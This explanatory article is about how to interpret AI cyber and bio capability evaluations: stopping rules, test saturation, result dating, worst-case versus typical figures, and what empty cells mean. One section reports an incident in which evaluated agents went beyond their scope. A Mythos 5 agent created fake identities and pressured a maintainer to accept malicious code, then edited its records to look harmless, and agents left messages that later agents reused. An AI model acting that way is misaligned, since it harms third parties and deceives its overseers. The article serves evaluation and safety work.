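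The tool's intervals also need some caution, because in one simulation they contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time. A narrow interval shows that the estimate has settled, but the estimate may still be wrong.

Testing on a costly range can be more efficient if it stops once the evidence is strong enough for a decision. Pilditch distinguishes this from stopping at a given precision, and traces such methods to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on quality control. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues also argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that the stopping rule should match the purpose, because ranking models and checking one during development need different amounts of evidence.

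Suppose a company will add protection if a model finishes a range 30% of the time, but not if it does so only 5% of the time. After s successes and f failures, the evidence favours the higher rate over the lower one by a factor of

(0.30/0.05)^s × (0.70/0.95)^f ≈ 6^s × 0.737^f.

Under Wald's method, the testers stop when this factor rises above 19 or falls below 1/19, which keeps the chance of each mistake to about 5%. Ten failures in a row would end the test, as would two successes with no more than two failures. This takes far fewer runs than measuring the success rate to within a few points, but the company has to consider the attacker's likely number of attempts when choosing the two rates. The success rate observed when such a test stops is biased, so any rate reported in the table should come from fresh runs.

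AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, lets evaluators add their own stopping rules. AISI's *Early Stopping* suggests skipping further repetitions of tasks that a model consistently passes or fails and concentrating on tasks near the edge of its ability. For a worst-case table, it is usually safe to stop repeating a task the model consistently passes, but stopping after repeated failures risks missing the model's first success.

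### When a test no longer tells models apart

A test is saturated when the models of interest all score so high that you can't tell which is better. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. The time and cost columns are still informative for these models, even though the outcome column is saturated.

A model can finish a test for the first time before the test is ready to retire. When the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower in May 2026, it had completed every cyber range AISI then used, as The Decoder reported. It still failed many of its runs, so later models could improve on its success rate. But AISI had no harder range in that set, so the outcome column could no longer record a greater achievement.

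A test with graded difficulty gives testers more warning before it stops measuring progress. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and none of the elite ones. A model could solve every easy challenge and still have room to improve on the test. When testers see models solving more of the lower grades, they can start preparing harder tasks while the top grade is still unsolved.

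Testers need to start early because hard tests take a long time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. According to CursDeGuvernare, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved the much harder Zero Energy, came out five months later. If AISI had waited for a model to finish The Last Ones before it started building, the new range would have been ready about when a model that could solve it was released. If that pace continued, testers would need to start building the next range before any model had finished the current one.

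AISI's prediction that Zero Energy would outlast every model released in 2026 was wrong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reports. The prediction was about the range AISI meant to build, and the router error made the actual range easier. The intended version might have lasted into 2027, but AISI had been revising its forecasts of cyber capability upward all year, so the error is probably not the whole explanation. Testers shouldn't plan when to replace a test based on their estimate of how long it will last.

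Once a model succeeds in every run, the table should include the label "at the limit of the test" beside the figure in that cell, because the model may be capable of much more and a later model with the same figure may be considerably better. More tokens might raise a figure marked "still rising", but evaluators need a harder test to measure any capability beyond the limit.

The harder test should get a new row, with the old row left as it was. Putting Zero Energy results in the row for The Last Ones could make progress look like decline, because a newer model might fail the harder range after an older one had finished the easier one. Rescaling the results doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how many steps of The Last Ones are equivalent to recovering one password hash in Zero Energy.

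Running some of the same models on both tests lets readers compare the two rows. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both finished The Last Ones by May 2026, but neither is among the three models for which AISI reported Zero Energy results. If GPT-5.5 failed Zero Energy, that would support the view that the new range is harder for models in practice as well as by design. A few runs would be enough, and they are easiest to do while the older models are still available.

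A row's name should also include the version of the test. AISI plans to strengthen Zero Energy's network isolation, so even a run that starts inside the network will differ slightly from the test the Astra models solved. If a model failed the new version, the stronger isolation might be the cause.

A test may become too easy for leading models while still being useful for others. In July 2026 AISI used The Last Ones to compare open-weight models, which hadn't yet matched Mythos Preview on it. A tester can stop running the leading models on an old range and continue with open or cheaper ones. The row can be closed once those models also finish the range every time.

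Tests can also become less useful because their contents become known. A model may have seen an old software flaw, and perhaps a published way to exploit it, during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Partly out of concern about exposure to old flaws, OpenAI also built an internal version, "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)", from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on this set too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory of old flaws alone therefore can't explain its advantage over the older model.

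Putting the months in the name is good practice because it shows how long the flaws had been public when the model was trained. A later set would need a different name and its own row, since one summer's flaws may be easier to exploit than the next winter's. The old set can still be used. A high score is hard to interpret if the model has seen the answers, but a model that fails despite having seen them has probably not mastered the skill.

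### Showing the age of a result

Readers also need to see how old a result is. Three public sites show this in different ways, although two of them measure safeguards rather than capability.

TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, a public tracker of dangerous capabilities, lists the best score for each capability and the number of months since it was updated. In April 2026 the counts ranged from 4 to 13 months. The best score for self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and obtain resources) was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68%, which had not been updated for 13 months. Readers can see from the count that a score may be out of date, and the count updates automatically.

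The count doesn't show why the score is old. Newer models may have done worse, or nobody may have tested them. The counts match the time since each leading model's release, so they seem to show the age of that model, not the time since the last test. Even a fairly low count can be falsely reassuring. The row for cyber attack showed a best score of 55%, six months old, in the same month that AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. Unlike a date, a count also becomes wrong once someone copies it into another document.

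Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, keeps a fixed record of results alongside a changing one. Its article *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The article carries a notice that its results are as of its launch on 1 December, with a link to a live leaderboard. Readers can therefore cite figures that stay the same and still find current ones. To show how a result changed in between, a site would also need to save dated copies of the live table.

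Scale AI, which provides data and testing for AI developers, has kept its old *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard online with the label "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". The test used 1,000 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Readers can still check old claims about the leaderboard, and the label discourages them from treating the ranking as current. But "deprecated" could mean that the test was too easy, had leaked or contained errors, and each of these would affect the old scores differently. The label would be much more useful with a short reason and a link to any replacement.

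A worst-case table can combine these methods by storing dates and calculating the age from them. It should keep the date of the last run separate from the date when someone last looked for new evidence, as living reviews do. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test version | First version, with the router error |
| Last run | 13 November 2026 |
| Last check for new evidence | 2 December 2026 |
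| Status | At the limit of the test |
| Reopen if | AISI releases results from the corrected range |
| Replacement | Next version, with separate rows for starting outside and inside the network |

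## Reading worst-case figures beside typical ones

Whether to use the worst-case figure or the typical one depends on the decision. A company deciding how well to guard a model's weights should use the worst-case figure. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing, and the company can't get the copy back. A company deciding whether to release the weights openly should also use the worst-case figure, preferably one measured after further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same things.

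An estimate of everyday harm needs typical figures, and it also needs to include how many people use the model and what they try to do with it. A rough count of successful misuses in a year is

successes = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × success rate of those that do.

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts, 5% get past the safeguards, and 20% of those succeed. That gives 100 successes. Someone who took a 100% success rate from a worst-case cell and forgot the safeguards would predict 10,000.

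The number of users can matter more than how often the model goes wrong. A model that gives harmful medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000 does so ten times a day if it has 100,000 conversations a day, and 10,000 times a day if it has 100 million.

| Decision | Figure to start from | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| How well to guard a model's weights | Worst case, safeguards off | Who might steal them |
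| Whether to release the weights | Worst case after further training | What open models can already do |
| Whether to strengthen safeguards before release | Worst case, safeguards off | How well the planned safeguards hold |
| How urgently a company should improve its defences | Worst case | The state of its network and how fast its staff respond |
| How much everyday harm a public service causes | Typical, safeguards on | Number of users and attempts |
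| Whether to use a model for routine work | Typical, on similar tasks | The cost of a mistake |

Typical figures are a poor guide to harms that are rare but very large. If one user in a million used a model to shut down a hospital, the average over all conversations would hardly change. Even the operator of an ordinary public service therefore needs worst-case figures for such harms.

### From a cell to a claim

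Each cell describes how a model did in a test, but readers usually want to know about a particular company, laboratory or country. CSIS suggests measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. CSIS pictures the actor's money, skills and equipment as a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible as a gate. A state starts on a higher rung than a novice, so the same help from a model might bring the state to the gate but leave the novice far below it.

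Five questions, adapted partly from CSIS's list of things to measure, are usually enough to get from a cell to a claim:

1. What exactly did the model do, and under what conditions?
2. Who might do the same in my situation, and what would they have to supply themselves?
3. Which obstacles in my situation did the test leave out, and which weaknesses?
4. How many attempts could they make, and what would a failed attempt cost them?
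5. Which decision would change if the claim were true?

The answers should fit in one or two sentences that state the actor, the action, the target and whatever is still unknown. The reader can stop there if a more precise claim would not change any decision.

### Zero Energy and the headlines

Most headlines about Zero Energy emphasized the completion time, including Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Five hours was the fastest of twelve runs, and the median run took about three times as long. "Hardest" here means the hardest range AISI had built, and an attacker could meet a much harder network.

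The NCSC read the result more carefully. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh warned that it didn't prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. One simulated network can't support that claim by itself, but Haigh also drew on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly sees, and noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He was comparing a worst-case capability with typical defences, which is the comparison most companies need. The claim is still vague, since "some share" could mean 2% or 40%.

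The range also differed from most real networks because it was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud identity service, real users or old systems. Real users fall for fraudulent messages, and old systems often have known flaws, so a real network may be easier to attack. A cloud identity service might be harder to attack, or might require skills that the range didn't test.

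Diario TI reports that the NCSC thought such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. An attack that began at 6 p.m. and took the median time would end at about 9:20 the next morning, and one as fast as the fastest run would end before midnight. A company whose staff check alerts only during office hours might record every step of the attack but react too late to keep control of its network.

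An attacker would also have to supply some things that AISI provided. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would first need to get into the network and then "avoid or outpace" any security team. The public version of the model also has safeguards. For the company with office-hours staff, it is therefore reasonable to conclude that someone who already had a foothold in its network, and a similarly capable model without safeguards, might take over its main accounts overnight. Nobody has tested whether an alert security team would stop them.

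That claim justifies night-time monitoring and the NCSC's advice to patch flaws in exposed systems within hours, but not telling the board that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break in within five hours.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that the developers' cyber filters were off. Some agents had started targeting real people and organisations.

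In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

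iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* leads with this behaviour. The headline is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it how often the behaviour occurred. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and its figures allow a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
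| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The pooled rate of 8% doesn't describe any of the models. It is an average weighted by the number of runs:

(43 × 21% + 35 × 3% + 44 × 0%) / 122 ≈ 8%.

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same rate of bad behaviour would have produced about 26 bad runs. Without the Mythos 5 runs, there would have been one bad run in 79, or about 1%. The pooled rate therefore depends heavily on how AISI divided its runs between the models. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would be even more misleading, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

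The rates for the individual models are also rough. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of their ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also misconfigured some prompts, making the task wrongly appear impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. If Mythos 5 got more of those prompts, some of the difference between the models may be due to AISI's mistake.

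An evaluator can decide whether to give agents open internet access from the worst run alone, because one success could have put malicious code into software that many people use. AISI said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and it responded by tightening network controls and planning live monitoring. A company deciding whether to let Mythos 5 work on its code needs to know how often the model does such things in ordinary work with safeguards on. That rate can't be worked out from the incident, and AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

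Anthropic has published something closer to a base rate. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the open internet during cyber evaluations, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found those four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of less than one in two million flagged transcripts. That is reassuring for ordinary use if the review didn't miss much. The rate isn't a good estimate for cyber evaluations, where all four incidents happened, and it doesn't cover the incident at AISI.

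### Expert scores and novices in the laboratory

In December 2025, the UK government announced that leading models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Tests that more closely measure whether a novice with a chatbot could now make a dangerous virus provide weaker evidence that they could.

CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% would succeed with the internet alone, 54% would succeed with the model. That would still be a large effect, but writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

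Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial in February 2026 that tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks in the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. CSIS describes this as no significant effect.

The percentages fit 4 successes among the 77 people with AI and 5 among the 76 without, so one more success in the AI group would have made the groups almost equal. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The models could have doubled the novices' chance of finishing without the trial detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 600 people.

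The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. It also measured the average effect on novices, which could be close to zero even if a few unusually able people benefited a lot. And it didn't test experts. CSIS reports that in 2026 researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. The result is striking, but the team supplied the laboratory, materials and expertise.

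The government also said in its announcement that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". This could be consistent with the trial if models help novices with some individual tasks but not enough to complete a long series of them. The statement isn't evidence that novices can complete the whole series.

An official deciding where to put biosecurity controls could reasonably claim that AI had helped non-experts plan, and that mid-2025 models hadn't been shown to help novices finish the physical work. That is a good reason to keep strict controls on physical materials, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, and to repeat the trial with newer models. A developer choosing safeguards for a new model can't wait for another trial, so it should assume that the model may help more than the mid-2025 ones did.

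### Do the tables exaggerate or understate?

Critics make two opposite complaints about worst-case results. One is that they exaggerate the danger, because real systems have safeguards and defenders. The other is that they understate it, because attackers have more time than testers. Both can be true of the same cell, because they concern different parts of an attack:

chance of success = chance of getting a capable model to cooperate × chance of getting into the network × chance of taking it over when nobody responds × chance that the defenders fail to stop it.

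Each factor here is conditional on the attacker having got past the earlier ones. A range like Zero Energy measures only the third. Suppose a test puts that factor at 30%, but a patient attacker could reach 60%, and the other three factors multiply to 5%. The attacker's overall chance is 60% of 5%, or 3%. The test result is half what the third factor should be, but anyone who treated it as the chance of a successful attack would overstate that chance tenfold.

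The complaint about exaggeration is right about many headlines, but it is weaker against a table that lists the missing defenders and disabled safeguards, because readers can allow for them. Safeguards can also fail. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and even at that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. One answer isn't enough to complete an attack, though, because the attacker needs the model to keep answering for hours and the company may close the account.

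A company's filters also don't protect anyone from stolen weights or open-weight models. Haigh's forecast that open models will catch up with the Astra models during 2027 is based on the past gap. AISI warned in July 2026 that its measurement of that gap couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The date is uncertain, but a company planning its defences for several years shouldn't rely on safeguards that only some models will have.

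In Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, rejects a more suspicious version of the complaint, that the tests are marketing for powerful models. He thinks OpenAI tried and failed to present what had happened as a public relations success. Developers do benefit when people think their models are powerful, so it makes sense to give more weight to results from outside testers.

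Good evidence supports the complaint about understatement. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November, and a criminal group could spend months. Some behaviour also takes time to appear. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. This is evidence about the model's tendencies, but a short test could miss a capability for the same reason.

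Making tests safer may cause them to understate capability even further, and running Zero Energy offline may have had this effect. After the July incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify giving agents internet access, though it hopes finer network controls will keep its ranges realistic.

However, AISI gets models from the developers with the cyber filters already off, while a criminal using the public service has to defeat the filters and keep doing so. More time helps attackers most when they already have the model's weights. The worst-case figure is therefore more likely to be too low for open or stolen models than for a closed model that most attackers can reach only through its filters.

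### Low and empty cells

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the cell for well-defended systems was empty because the test ranges had no active defenders. The blank meant that AISI had not tested the model against such systems, so it was a mistake to read it as a "no."

A low cell can also mislead. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later reported that the same model had taken over the hardened network in Zero Energy in every completed run. The findings are compatible because the targets were different and a router error made AISI's easier than intended. But a company would have been wrong to read Irregular's sentence as a guarantee for any hardened network.

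Developers have nevertheless used low results to argue that their models are safe. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that in 2025 they usually didn't explain why the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still thought the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with human performance or saying what score would change its conclusion.

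Developers' best reply is that some tests can rule out a danger. Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic making this argument about a set of hacking challenges. Real systems run more complex software, are updated quickly and resist repeated break-ins, so a model that can't consistently solve the challenges is unlikely to help much in a real operation. The argument is sound if the harm can't be done without the skill being tested.

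It also depends on how likely the test is to find the skill if the model has it. Suppose there is a chance d that a model is dangerous before the test, a dangerous model would pass with probability q, and a harmless one would always fail. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous is

d(1 − q) / [d(1 − q) + (1 − d)].

If d is 20% and q is 95%, a failure lowers the chance to about 1%. If weak tools or a small token budget reduce q to 50%, the chance is still 11%. An empty cell means there was no test, so q is effectively zero and the chance stays at 20%.

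Stein-Perlman gives an example that suggests q can be low. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a low score is a poor basis for ruling out a capability when a different tester can get more than twice that score from an older model.

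A test also can't rule out a dangerous capability once a model passes it. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic didn't repeat this for Claude 4 and said only that the models were below the threshold.

Developers have a fair reason not to publish everything, since a detailed account of a dangerous test could help someone cause harm. But without giving away the questions or answers, they can usually explain why a skill is necessary, how they tried to draw it out, and what score would have changed their conclusion. Even then, new blanks will keep appearing. In an interview with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, GCHQ (the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC) said that testing every capability of an AI system is unrealistic,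 and argued that this makes it more important to design systems to be secure from the start.
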